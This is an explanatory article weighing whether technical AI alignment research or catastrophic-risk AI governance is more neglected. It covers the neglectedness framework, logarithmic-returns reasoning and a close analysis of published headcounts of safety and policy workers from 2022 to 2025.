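# Is Catastrophic-Risk AI Governance or Technical Alignment Research More Neglected?

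## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

Technical alignment research and catastrophic-risk governance both aim to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm on a very large scale. Alignment researchers are scientists and engineers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. People in catastrophic-risk governance work on laws, institutions and international agreements as researchers, advocates or government officials. Both fields are small compared with the industry that builds AI. People who want to join or fund them have argued for years about which is more neglected, meaning which currently has fewer people and less money.

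The two fields are hard to compare partly because neither has clear boundaries. Counts of alignment researchers usually include people who do other safety work, and counts of AI policy staff include many who work mainly on copyright, trade or defence.

### Which risks count

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, covers a broad range of AI's dangers. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the sustainable-development institute IISD, lists the report's three categories: malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, from unreliability to loss of control; and systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market.

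Three catastrophic outcomes matter for the comparison. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems carry out plans that nobody wanted and people can no longer stop them. The second is mass-casualty misuse, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen. The third is a seizure of power, in which a small group uses AI to gain and keep more power over everyone else than any group has had before. Biased hiring software and job losses can do serious damage, but they are outside the scope of this comparison.

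The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, sets a fairly low threshold for catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model (one of the most capable models) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the incidents covered include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out autonomously.

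Many people in the field have something far worse in mind. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) discusses existential risks, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Whether the threshold is 50 casualties or the end of human control changes who counts as working on catastrophic risk. An engineer who defends a power grid against AI-assisted hackers counts under California's definition, but perhaps not under Qureshi's.

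### Alignment research and the safety work around it

Much of an alignment researcher's week looks like any other scientist's. In *What is it like doing AI safety work*, Scott Emmons of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, describes a typical day. He reads papers in the morning, when he concentrates best, then meets collaborators and answers email. After the lab's weekly meeting, where a colleague presents research, he may write code for a few hours and finish with administration. He also advises undergraduates and reviews other people's papers.

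*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, distinguishes empirical from theoretical work. Empirical researchers experiment on existing models. They think of a way a model might behave dangerously, build and run a test for it, and try out remedies, which takes a lot of programming. Theorists look for properties that a safe system should have, then try to design an algorithm with those properties or a method for checking whether a system has them. They may spend months proving theorems. Both kinds of researcher work at AI companies, universities and nonprofits.

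Not all of these people work on alignment. Misalignment, in the guide's usage, means that AI systems aim at things people do not want, and the alignment problem is the problem of finding a technical way to prevent it. Technical safety research is wider. It also includes:

- misuse prevention, such as training a model so that it is hard to use for dangerous purposes;
- control, which means keeping a system from causing harm even if it is unsafe;
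- robustness, so that a model's good behaviour survives unfamiliar inputs;
- evaluation, such as testing whether a model has dangerous abilities.

Misuse shows the difference most clearly. A model that does exactly what its user wants is aligned with that user, but if the user wants a pathogen, that kind of alignment makes things worse, and someone else has to build the safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides its staff this way, with one team analysing safeguards against misuse and separate control and alignment teams working on loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) is broader still, with whole topics on predicting AI's downstream effects and on secure infrastructure for evaluations.

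Some researchers define alignment research even more narrowly. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) separates "scalable alignment" from other alignment work. Developers were then aligning models largely by having people rate their answers, and Aschenbrenner expected that method to fail once models became too capable for the raters to judge. By his standard, work on keeping a chatbot polite hardly counted. Most published counts include technical safety researchers of every kind, so a reader who treats the total as the number of alignment researchers will overestimate how many people work on alignment.

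### The jobs in governance

Allan Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI when it was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described AI governance as the question of how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI. In practice, governance researchers work on narrower questions, such as which tests a law should require before a company releases a model, or how an agreement to limit computing power might work, and write answers that officials could use.

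80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* gives the example of researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, who began studying export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. When the government later needed advice, they had it ready, and they testified to Congress. The same guide reports that several experts warn that much governance research may prove useless, and that even in hindsight it is hard to tell which research was useful. Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of such research lies outside its findings, mainly in the expertise, credibility and contacts that researchers build up and can draw on when a decision is near.

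Advocates try to bring the decision about. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, leticiagarcia (2025), a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, gives a detailed account of briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians in about half a year. The adviser wrote to politicians cold, followed up persistently, met those who agreed for about 45 minutes, and tried to end each meeting by asking who else might be interested. Most of the politicians knew AI only from occasional use of a chatbot, and hardly any had staff with time to study it. One in three went on to support the group's campaign publicly, which meant acknowledging a concern that AI could cause human extinction. That rate is striking, but these politicians had already agreed to a meeting, and much more than their public support would be needed to pass a law.

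Other advocates negotiate over the text of bills. California's SB 53 was the second attempt at such a law, after the governor vetoed the more ambitious SB 1047. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* recounts how the advocacy groups that co-sponsored SB 53 started again with the bill's author within months of the veto. The author's team gave up a requirement for outside audits to keep the bill from failing.

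Government officials also work on AI governance. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) is a recruitment notice for the body that enforces the EU's AI Act. A technology specialist there may build benchmarks for the systemic risks of general-purpose models, run evaluations and work with lawyers to investigate suspected breaches. The office can demand documents, order corrective action and impose fines. In Washington, the job is more likely to involve drafting a bill for a congressional committee or settling the details of a rule with other agencies. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, this sort of implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than a lack of good ideas.

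The EU notice also shows how the two areas overlap. It seeks people with experience in interpretability (the study of why models do what they do) and model alignment, among other specialists. Someone who takes that job does technical work for a regulator, so they would count as technical by skill but as governance by employer. Aschenbrenner used a different rule, classing one nonprofit's model evaluations as governance because they bought time without directly solving the technical problem.

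### The disagreement

The case that alignment is more neglected starts with how few people work on AI safety compared with AI capabilities. Aschenbrenner counted, generously, a few hundred safety researchers and roughly a hundred thousand machine learning researchers, and he thought very few of the safety researchers were working on the core problem. His numbers are old, but *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research*, which uses figures for 2025, reports that the resources for capabilities still exceed those for safety by orders of magnitude. It also reports that some researchers doubt that most safety work will lead to a robust solution to alignment.

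On this view, AI policy has no comparable shortage. Legislatures hold hearings on AI, ministries write strategies for it, large companies employ policy staff, and universities have institutes for AI law and ethics. A newcomer to alignment, unlike a newcomer to policy, might be one of a handful of people in the world working on a particular problem. If nobody solves that problem, there may be no safe system for even a well-drafted law to require.

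Those who think governance is more neglected reply that the field is much less crowded than it looks. The 80,000 Hours guide to US government work warns readers that most of their colleagues there will not be prioritising AI safety. One House subcommittee has artificial intelligence in its name but deals mainly with intellectual property, and other committees focus on weapons procurement or competition with China. Michael Dickens, whom the research group Rethink Priorities commissioned to survey the field, argues that AI companies' policy spending does mostly harm, since most of it goes to fighting safety regulation. On this account, many of the people who appear to work on AI governance are opposing safety regulation, and few are trying to reduce catastrophic risk.

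Dickens points out that AI companies put significant money into technical safety research, and that philanthropic funders also give more to technical research than to policy. The companies have a commercial motive too, because customers want models that follow instructions. It is hard to think of a similar motive for a company to fund campaigns for rules that would bind it. Dickens finds the greatest shortage in advocacy, and a smaller one in policy research.

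He says this is an impression and that he made no serious attempt to measure the two sides. A more basic difficulty is that the two camps often make different comparisons. Aschenbrenner's ratio compares alignment with capabilities research and leaves out governance. Dickens compares policy with technical safety research as a whole, including control, interpretability and monitoring. Both could be right, because alignment could be tiny compared with the industry while catastrophic-risk governance is smaller than technical safety research. Deciding which field is more neglected requires comparing only the work on catastrophic risk in each, excluding work that merely shares the label.

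### Who needs to know

The answer is most obviously useful to people choosing a career. Qureshi argues that because only a few thousand people work on the most important risks from advanced AI, each additional person can make a bigger difference. The same reasoning applies to choosing between areas within the field, but only for someone who could work in either. Alignment research requires a strong quantitative background, while advocacy requires someone who enjoys meeting strangers and can accept partial success.

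Donors have more freedom because they can fund work they have no aptitude for. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens gives his conclusion that policy and advocacy are more neglected as one of his main reasons for choosing recipients. A large foundation has a harder decision because it can change the size of a field by itself. It has to consider what shortage will remain after its grants, and whether there are enough capable people to hire with the money.

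Neglectedness describes how little effort a problem receives now. None of these users should treat it as a measure of importance, since some problems receive little effort because they deserve little. The case for governance often rests on importance instead. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites tentative estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction. Both estimates concern how much political action could achieve, not how many people are already working on it.

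A shortage of people working on a problem also doesn't show that it is easy to make progress on, and Dickens treats this as a separate question. He thinks that neither technical research nor policy is likely to prevent extinction, but he is more hopeful about policy because the public favours regulation and only a veto stopped SB 1047 from becoming law. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, was hopeful about alignment because so few people had seriously tried to solve it that their failure so far was almost no evidence that it couldn't be solved.

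The two kinds of work also affect each other's value. Dafoe noted that they are sometimes substitutes, since less competition between AI developers would lighten the burden on safety researchers by giving them more time. At other times each needs the other. Governments that agree to limit AI development will want to verify that their rivals comply, and engineers will have to build the tools for that.

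## How is neglectedness defined and measured?

The term "neglectedness" comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. *Neglectedness*, an entry on the movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum, defines it as the amount of resources currently going to a problem. Taken literally, this definition would make a problem more neglected the more resources it received, so some writers prefer to call problems more or less crowded. Under either term, people count resources to predict marginal value, which is how much good one more person or dollar would do. Estimating marginal value from resource counts requires some assumptions.

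### The three factors

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits marginal value into three factors. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the original version, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute. The formula is:

good done / extra unit = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra unit)

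An extra unit is one more person or one more dollar. The three factors, from left to right, are scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is the good that would come from solving a given share of the problem. Solvability, which many writers call tractability, is the share of the problem that people would solve with a given percentage increase in resources. In practice, 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the remaining problem people would solve by doubling their effort.

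Neglectedness is the easiest of the three factors to compute. If R people work on a problem, one more person increases the workforce by a fraction 1/R. A newcomer adds 2% to a field of 50 people and 0.2% to a field of 500. Neglectedness is therefore one over total resources, multiplied by 100 to give a percentage.

Suppose 200 people work on a problem, 1% more staff would solve 0.05% of it, and solving 1% of it would do 10 units of good. Adding one person would increase staff by 0.5%, which would solve 0.025% of the problem and do 0.25 units of good.

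*Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the framework, correctly points out that the middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra unit, which is what we set out to estimate, and that any other quantity could be inserted in the numerator and denominator in the same way. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that the identity is true however results depend on effort, so it isn't informative by itself about the prospects for future work. The identity is still useful in practice, because hardly anyone can guess directly what one more alignment researcher would achieve, but it is possible to count the existing researchers and form a rough opinion about what twice as many could do.

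The essay also objects that the formula breaks down for a problem nobody works on, because any contribution is then an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem already receives at least $1 million, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

### From a headcount to the value of one more person

The formula doesn't contain diminishing returns. To bring them in, people usually assume that the total value V of the work in a field grows with the natural logarithm of its resources:

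V = k · ln(R)

Here k is a constant that combines scale and solvability. A logarithm rises by the same amount every time R doubles, so growing from 100 people to 200 does as much good as growing from 1,000 to 2,000, although the second expansion takes ten times as many recruits. Differentiating with respect to R gives the value of one more person:

dV/dR = k / R

With half as many people the value is k/(R/2), which is 2k/R. Halving the people doubles the value of one more.

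In a hypothetical example, field A has 200 people, field B has 800, and k is 1,000 in both. One more person does 1,000/200 = 5 units of good in A and 1,000/800 = 1.25 in B. A is four times as neglected, and a newcomer does four times as much good there.

Now suppose k is 6,000 in B, perhaps because its work could remove more of the risk or because progress is easier there. One more person is then worth 7.5 units in B and still 5 in A, so B is the better choice even though it has four times the staff. The two fields break even when k is 4,000 in B, where B's advantage in k equals A's advantage in neglectedness.

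Moving someone from A to B does good on balance until k/R is equal in both fields, which happens when staff are in proportion to k. In this example, k is six times as large in B, so the best division of the 1,000 people is about 143 in A and 857 in B. Reaching it would mean moving about 57 people from A, the neglected field, to B, the crowded one.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that k can differ only so much between real fields, at least where the difference comes from solvability. Suppose one doubling of resources gives a 10% chance of solving a problem. A problem ten times less solvable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance, and most problems that people can solve at all are easier than that. The post concludes that solvability usually varies by a factor of 100 to 1,000 among the problems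 people analyse. Although that range is narrow for comparing AI with malaria, it is very wide for two fields of roughly similar size, where even a fivefold difference in k would outweigh a threefold difference in staff. Dickens's hopes for policy and Aschenbrenner's for alignment amount to opposite guesses about k.

### Where the logarithm comes from

In this literature the assumption goes back to a series of essays that Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2014 and 2015. (The name he gave it is older. *The Law of Logarithmic Returns* (2009) is a chapter in a reader on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher.)

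He began with problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. In his model, a problem produces no benefit until total effort reaches some threshold, and then produces all of it at once. Someone who has no idea where the threshold is should spread their probability fairly evenly across orders of magnitude. If they think a problem will take between 10 and 10,000 person-years, then, as judged before work starts, each doubling of effort within that range adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success, whether from 10 person-years to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The expected benefit therefore grows logarithmically with effort.

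Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, used this to derive the marginal value of extra work. The value is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is all the effort so far, and k is tractability alone, without the scale that k included in the example above. He noticed that B, 1/z and k correspond to scale, neglectedness and tractability. Because he had not set out to reproduce this three-factor model, he took the agreement as some evidence that the informal model was sound.

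Cotton-Barratt also concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two factors. His formula uses only the logarithm of the amount of work still to do, so even a very bad guess about that amount rarely changes the answer by more than about tenfold. But he made exceptions for problems that are probably impossible or that certainly can't be solved soon. A reader who suspects that alignment is impossible, or that a binding treaty is out of the question for decades, therefore can't rely on this conclusion.

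Alignment and governance each contain many problems, so comparing them requires an argument about whole fields. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field whose problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with similar numbers at each level and no link between how hard a problem is and how much good solving it does. If people solve the easiest problems first, the problems that take ten person-years each yield roughly the same total benefit as those that take one, but require ten times the effort. Value therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of resources. He meant this to apply to research and to lobbying for a range of related policy changes, so it covers both alignment and governance.

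The logarithmic law is only approximate. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, a field had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and people worked on all of them in parallel. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort cut marginal value by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have cut it by a factor of 2. He expects the approximation to be worst near the beginning and end of a field, and he excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next. In *Part 4: The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) found support for the law in data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves, quality of life and the history of research, none of which closely resembles passing legislation.

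According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy tended to assume logarithmic returns by default, citing Cotton-Barratt's model. Under that assumption, halving a field's funding doubles the value of one more dollar. But in 2021 Open Philanthropy used a gentler curve for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with marginal value proportional to funding to the power −0.375. On that curve, halving the funding raises the value of one more dollar by only about 30%. Inferring that one field offers twice the marginal value of another because a count shows it has half the resources therefore assumes logarithmic returns.

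### Four meanings of "neglected"

*Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) collects three definitions in use. Under the first, a cause is neglected if more resources would allow people to carry out more promising projects. Under the second, it is neglected if you care about it much more than the rest of society does. The third measures neglectedness by the number of people or dollars now going to the cause. Oesterheld argues that only the first matters in itself, since it is close to a calculation of expected value. The other two are easier to measure but are only proxies for the first, and translating them into it requires knowing the scale and shape of the diminishing-returns curve.

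Both proxies are common in arguments about AI risk. People also commonly call a problem neglected when it has fewer resources than it deserves, or when one particular solution to it has few. In a hypothetical case, governments and foundations spend $2 billion a year on a disease, nearly all of it on drugs, while one small laboratory has $500,000 a year for a kind of vaccine that nobody has tried. Whether the disease is neglected depends on which of these meanings is used.

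Judged by resources alone, a problem with $2 billion behind it is not neglected, as it ranks among the more crowded problems on 80,000 Hours' scoring scale. A headcount measures neglectedness in this same sense.

The disease could still have less funding than it deserves. If it kills enough people, and research on it goes well enough, the best budget might be $3 billion. You can't tell this from spending alone; you need an estimate of k, as with field B, which was short of people despite its size. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes the related point that if funders allocated money at random, a small budget would be strong evidence of high marginal value. But most funders give at least some thought to where their money goes. If they all judged perfectly, every field would have resources in proportion to its k, one more dollar would do the same good everywhere, and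 the size of a field's budget would not indicate its marginal value.

Whether other funders undervalue the disease depends on their motives. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), a research note by Paul Christiano, later a prominent alignment researcher, gives the classic argument. Society has many ways to invest, each with diminishing returns, and it spends on each until the last dollar buys equal value by its own standards. If you care about some outcome K times as much as society does, the last dollar spent on it is therefore worth K times as much to you. Someone who cares ten times as much as the average person about animal suffering should expect spending on it to be about ten times as effective, other things being equal.

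In the disease case, if the other funders value patients' lives exactly as you do, K is 1 and there is no bonus, even if they have misjudged the science and spend too little.

The argument has limits that matter for AI. It applies only to opportunities that society almost takes, since those it never considers may be worthless. It should also compare you with the marginal funder, who cares least but still pays for some of the work, rather than with the average person. And it fails where you and society disagree about what counts as a cost. The note's example is a regulatory change whose costs and benefits nearly balance by ordinary standards. Society would accept the change but wouldn't push for it, so the simple argument implies infinite returns to anyone who does. More likely, people with values like yours are already pushing for it. 80,000 Hours was unsure how much weight to give the argument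 overall.

This argument is also hard to use for choosing between alignment and governance, because both aim to prevent the same catastrophes. Someone who cares ten times as much about those catastrophes as society does should value both ten times as highly. The argument supports choosing one over the other only if outsiders pay for one of them for their own reasons, such as AI companies' commercial motive for alignment work.

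The vaccine receives one four-thousandth of the money that goes to the disease, so as a solution it is very neglected. Perhaps funders have overlooked it, or perhaps biologists have good reason to think it can't work. According to 80,000 Hours, an area's neglectedness is a good sign only if others are neglecting it for bad reasons.

AI policy may well resemble the disease. A ministry with a large AI department might employ nobody who knows how to verify a limit on computing power. You can't tell from the department's size whether the ministry overlooked this expertise or deliberately chose not to hire for it.

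### Choices in any count of AI risk work

Counts of the people working in alignment and governance depend on several decisions made beforehand, each of which can change the result by a large factor.

The comparison can depend on whether neglectedness is measured in people or money. If 100 technical researchers cost $1 million each, including computing power, and 100 policy staff cost $200,000 each, the two groups are equally neglected by headcount, but the technical side is five times as crowded by money. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on both measures, adding two points for each tenfold decrease in people or money, and uses the lower score. Here the technical side would get 6 and the policy side about 7.4. On its own, that gap is within the range 80,000 Hours treats as a close call, which is a difference of three points or fewer in the total score, or a factor of up to about 32.

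*A formalization of negelectness* warns against blending measures of funding and talent. A field with plenty of money and few skilled people needs people, and calling it "somewhat neglected" hides that. In a reply to *Against neglectedness*, a member of 80,000 Hours suggested modelling effective resources as the square root of funding times talent. If funding quadruples and the number of people stays the same, effective resources double, and one more person adds twice as much to them. But if value grows with the logarithm of effective resources, each additional unit is now worth half as much, so the two effects cancel. On those assumptions, the value of one more person depends only on how many people the field already has, and the value of one more dollar only on how much funding it already has. Headcount is then the relevant measure for someone choosing a career, and budget is the relevant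 measure for a donor.

Narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones. 80,000 Hours notes that malaria will seem more pressing than global health, because it is an especially promising part of global health, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Measuring scale and neglectedness for the same definition of the problem guards against this. If you cut a problem in half, with half the staff and half the benefit, neglectedness (1/R) doubles, scale halves, and the estimated marginal value stays the same. If you count half the staff but the whole benefit, the estimate doubles only because the definition changed. Comparing "scalable alignment", as Aschenbrenner defined it, with the whole of AI policy would be the same kind of mistake.

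Defining a field more narrowly can make it look much more neglected. *Against neglectedness* identifies four charities that seem to focus on factory farming in a list of 76 British animal charities. Many effective altruists consider factory farming the most important near-term problem in animal welfare. Counting all 76 charities would have made the field look nineteen times as crowded.

**Current or cumulative effort.** Cotton-Barratt's z is everything invested in a field so far, whereas most published counts give the number of people working in it today. An old field and a young one with the same number of people today can have very different cumulative totals. By his formula, a field with 400 people now has accumulated 8,400 person-years of work if it has always grown by 5% a year, but only 800 if it has doubled every year.

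Whether to measure neglectedness by the cumulative total or the current rate of work depends on what everyone else will do. Cotton-Barratt uses the cumulative total for a sole funder deciding whether to pay for research now or later. If others will continue regardless, extra work mainly brings the solution forward, so the current rate matters more. For example, if 100 people are working on a problem in the year they solve it, one extra person-year beforehand brings the solution forward by a hundredth of a year, or less than four days. Future growth also matters, because a field that is small today may be crowded by the time a student finishes training for it.

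A measure of neglectedness can count work by its stated aim or by its actual effect. A company engineer who makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably to please customers might also reduce the risk of losing control of later systems. An official who restricts chip exports because of military rivalry might slow dangerous development. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort and gives the example of ageing, where most progress has probably come from biomedical research with other aims. It usually counts only people deliberately working on the problem and accounts for indirect effort by lowering its estimate of solvability.

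It is easy to forget to correct for incidental work. Suppose 100 people work on a problem deliberately, and other people's incidental contributions equal the work of 900 more. If the value of adding one person is k divided by the number already contributing, that value is k/1,000. Counting only the 100 gives k/100, which is ten times too high. Someone who counts this way can correct the estimate by cutting k to a tenth, because doubling the 100 would raise the true total by only 10%. Oesterheld warns against both leaving a consideration out of all the factors and including it in two of them.

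Estimates of neglectedness depend partly on whether opposing effort is subtracted. Some climate activists promote nuclear power and others campaign against it. *Against neglectedness* observes that even if their efforts cancelled out perfectly, all of them would count as resources going to climate change, and the problem would look less neglected. This matters much more for governance than for alignment, since few people work to stop alignment research from succeeding. If an AI safety law has 300 advocates and 200 lobbyists against it, the total is 500 if both sides count, 300 if only the advocates count, and 100 if the lobbyists are subtracted. Subtraction assumes that one lobbyist cancels exactly one advocate. If the lobbyists outnumber the advocates, it also makes R negative, and k/R no longer means anything.

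## How many people work in each area?

About 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on AI governance, policy and advocacy, according to Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most recent count that separates the two. In 2022, he counted roughly 300 in technical safety and 100 in governance. On these figures, governance has almost caught up. But part of the increase comes from adding people who were already doing the work in 2022, and all of these numbers involve a good deal of guessing about who counts.

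### Estimates from 2022 and 2023

McAleese's first count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), lists organisations and estimates how many researchers each had. It defines AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes work on self-driving cars and biased algorithms. It counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work 20 hours a week count as one. McAleese used an organisation's own staff page where he could. Otherwise he asked employees, counted people who had written safety papers and posts, or looked at LinkedIn.

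McAleese's technical table adds up to 277 people and his non-technical table to 86, which he rounded to 300 and 100. The ranges are wide, at 99 to 558 for technical work and 41 to 203 for non-technical work. He added up his low guesses for every organisation and then his high ones, so the true total would be near either end only if almost all his guesses were wrong in the same direction. That could happen, since too broad a definition would inflate every entry.

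McAleese's largest technical entry, 80 people, covers those outside any organisation on his list. He went through everyone who had posted in the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and counted the independent researchers, graduate students and trainees he hadn't already included. The matching non-technical entry is 10 people, which he guessed from Google Scholar profiles.

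Readers disputed the non-technical total from the start. One thought about 55 was more accurate than the 93 in an early version, because several of the institutes did little work on AI safety. McAleese dropped two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers and cut the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, from 10 people to 4. He kept the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at 10, although the reader had heard from a reliable source that the number was much lower.

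A few months later, 80,000 Hours' *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) estimated the total at about 400 FTEs, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters were in technical safety research and the rest in strategy, governance research and advocacy. Hilton left out people still training for the field, and AI ethics work that might reduce existential risk only indirectly. He also left out engineers who built systems that safety researchers might use, but built them mainly for other purposes.

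He reached the figure by averaging three estimates. He made the first by going through AI Watch, a database of organisations and people in the field. He adapted the second from a count by Gavin Leech that included a share of academic research. He took the third from McAleese, with small changes to the categories.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) | Technical staff per governance worker |
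|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 1.3 |
| Leech's count, with academia | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 5.8 |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 3.3 |

The geometric means are about 312 and 107, which gives Hilton's three-to-one split. McAleese's count is one of the inputs, so the close match between the two totals only weakly confirms either. The last column shows that three reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.3 to 5.8 for the same point in time, so a later ratio of 1.3 from yet another method doesn't by itself show that anything changed.

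The three methods give closer estimates for governance (81 to 151 people) than for technical work (196 to 580). The highest technical figure also includes academics, many of whom belong to no safety organisation. Hilton acknowledged that AI Watch could miss organisations, list the same person twice or include people who had left the field.

Hilton also guessed that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff, but his 90% interval for that number ran from 2 to 2,357. He spent about two days on the exercise and doubted that more time would help, because most of the uncertainty was about what counts as working on the problem. His previous figure was 300. He attributed the increase to a better estimate and did not think the field had grown much.

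### The count of September 2025

McAleese later estimated the numbers again from a much longer list of organisations. He used Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, to find organisations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. For the non-technical ones, where often only some employees work on AI safety, he guessed what fraction did.

As first published, the count had 620 active technical FTEs at 68 organisations and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45. A reader noticed that Apart Research, a safety research group, appeared twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese now lists it once, with 30, and gives the technical total as 604 at 67 organisations. He also raised the non-technical total to 500 at 49 organisations, though the table in the post still has the original 45. Neither revision changes the picture much. Adding up the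 tables by category gives these totals:

| Technical category | FTEs | Non-technical category | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly empirical | 190 | Governance | 223 |
| Interpretability | 122 | Research | 161 |
| Evaluations | 100 | Advocacy | 79 |
| Language-model safety | 82 | Forecasting | 20 |
| All other | 110 | Watchdog and whistleblower support | 6 |
| **Total** | **604** | **Total** | **489** |

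McAleese gave each organisation one category per table, so the categories are only a rough guide to what people do. He put all 40 of the technical staff he listed for Anthropic, a leading AI developer, under interpretability. He put all 50 people at the European AI Office, the largest non-technical entry, under governance, although some of its jobs are technical. He did split the UK AI Security Institute between the tables, with 50 people in the technical one and 25 in the non-technical one.

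The "non-technical" category also includes people outside governance, such as 15 at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The technical table likewise covers more than research, since it includes 48 people at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mostly train researchers or give them somewhere to work.

Fitting curves to the years from 2010 to 2025, McAleese found that technical FTEs had grown by 21% a year and technical organisations by 24%. On the non-technical side a straight line fitted well, although growth sped up around 2023, and he put the rate at about 30% a year. (A straight line has no constant percentage rate, so this can only be an average.)

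These growth rates are too low because McAleese had no staff numbers for past years and assumed that each organisation had always been its current size. His estimate therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. The total rises only when a new organisation opens, not when an existing one hires, which makes the early totals too high. In 2022 he assumed instead that each organisation grew steadily from zero, and estimated growth of 28% a year for technical researchers. Because the methods differ, the drop from 28% to 21% doesn't show that growth slowed. If anything, growth exceeded his expectations, since the 2022 model predicted only 484 technical FTEs for 2025.

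Directly comparing the totals of the two counts gives very different growth rates, about 30% a year for technical work and nearly 80% for non-technical work. The 30% and 80% figures for governance conflict, and much of the difference comes from which organisations McAleese included each time.

### Growth or a longer list?

There were 3.2 technical people for every non-technical one in 2022. In 2025 there were about 1.3 according to the originally published figures, and slightly fewer after corrections. Matching the organisations in the two sets of tables shows where the increase came from.

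| | Technical, 2022 | Technical, 2025 | Non-technical, 2022 | Non-technical, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations named in 2022 | 197 | 223 | 76 | 166 |
| "Other" people | 80 | none | 10 | none |
| Older organisations, new to the list | none | 143 | none | 128 |
| Organisations founded since 2023 | none | 238 | none | 195 |
| **Total** | **277** | **604** | **86** | **489** |

Nearly a third of the non-technical increase comes from 13 organisations that existed in 2022 but that McAleese hadn't listed. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both study the effects of AI on society broadly. The technical list also gained 143 people at older organisations that were previously unlisted. Including all these organisations overstates how fast both fields grew, but it hardly affects the ratio between them, which is still 1.3 without them (461 technical and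 361 non-technical people).

The "Other" row missing from McAleese's 2025 count matters more. It had covered the independent researchers, students and trainees who made up more than a quarter of his earlier technical total. A few are now listed under their own names, but most people in these groups are probably missing. Adding back 80 of them raises the ratio to 1.5.

McAleese's estimates for some organisations also changed for no obvious reason. He had lowered his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre to 4 people after complaints in 2022, but later listed it with 25. One of its researchers told him that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI, which would make it about 6. On the technical side, he had lowered his estimate for the Center for Human-Compatible AI from 25 people to 10, but a member of that group put the number at around 18. With these two corrections as well,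 the ratio is 1.6.

None of this restores the 3:1 ratio of 2022. The best evidence of a real shift comes from organisations founded since 2023, which employ 238 technical and 195 non-technical people. The earlier count can't have missed these organisations, because they didn't exist yet. The non-technical group includes 85 people at government bodies in London, Brussels and Washington. They may not all work on catastrophic risk, and recounting policy organisations by aim would probably reduce the total.

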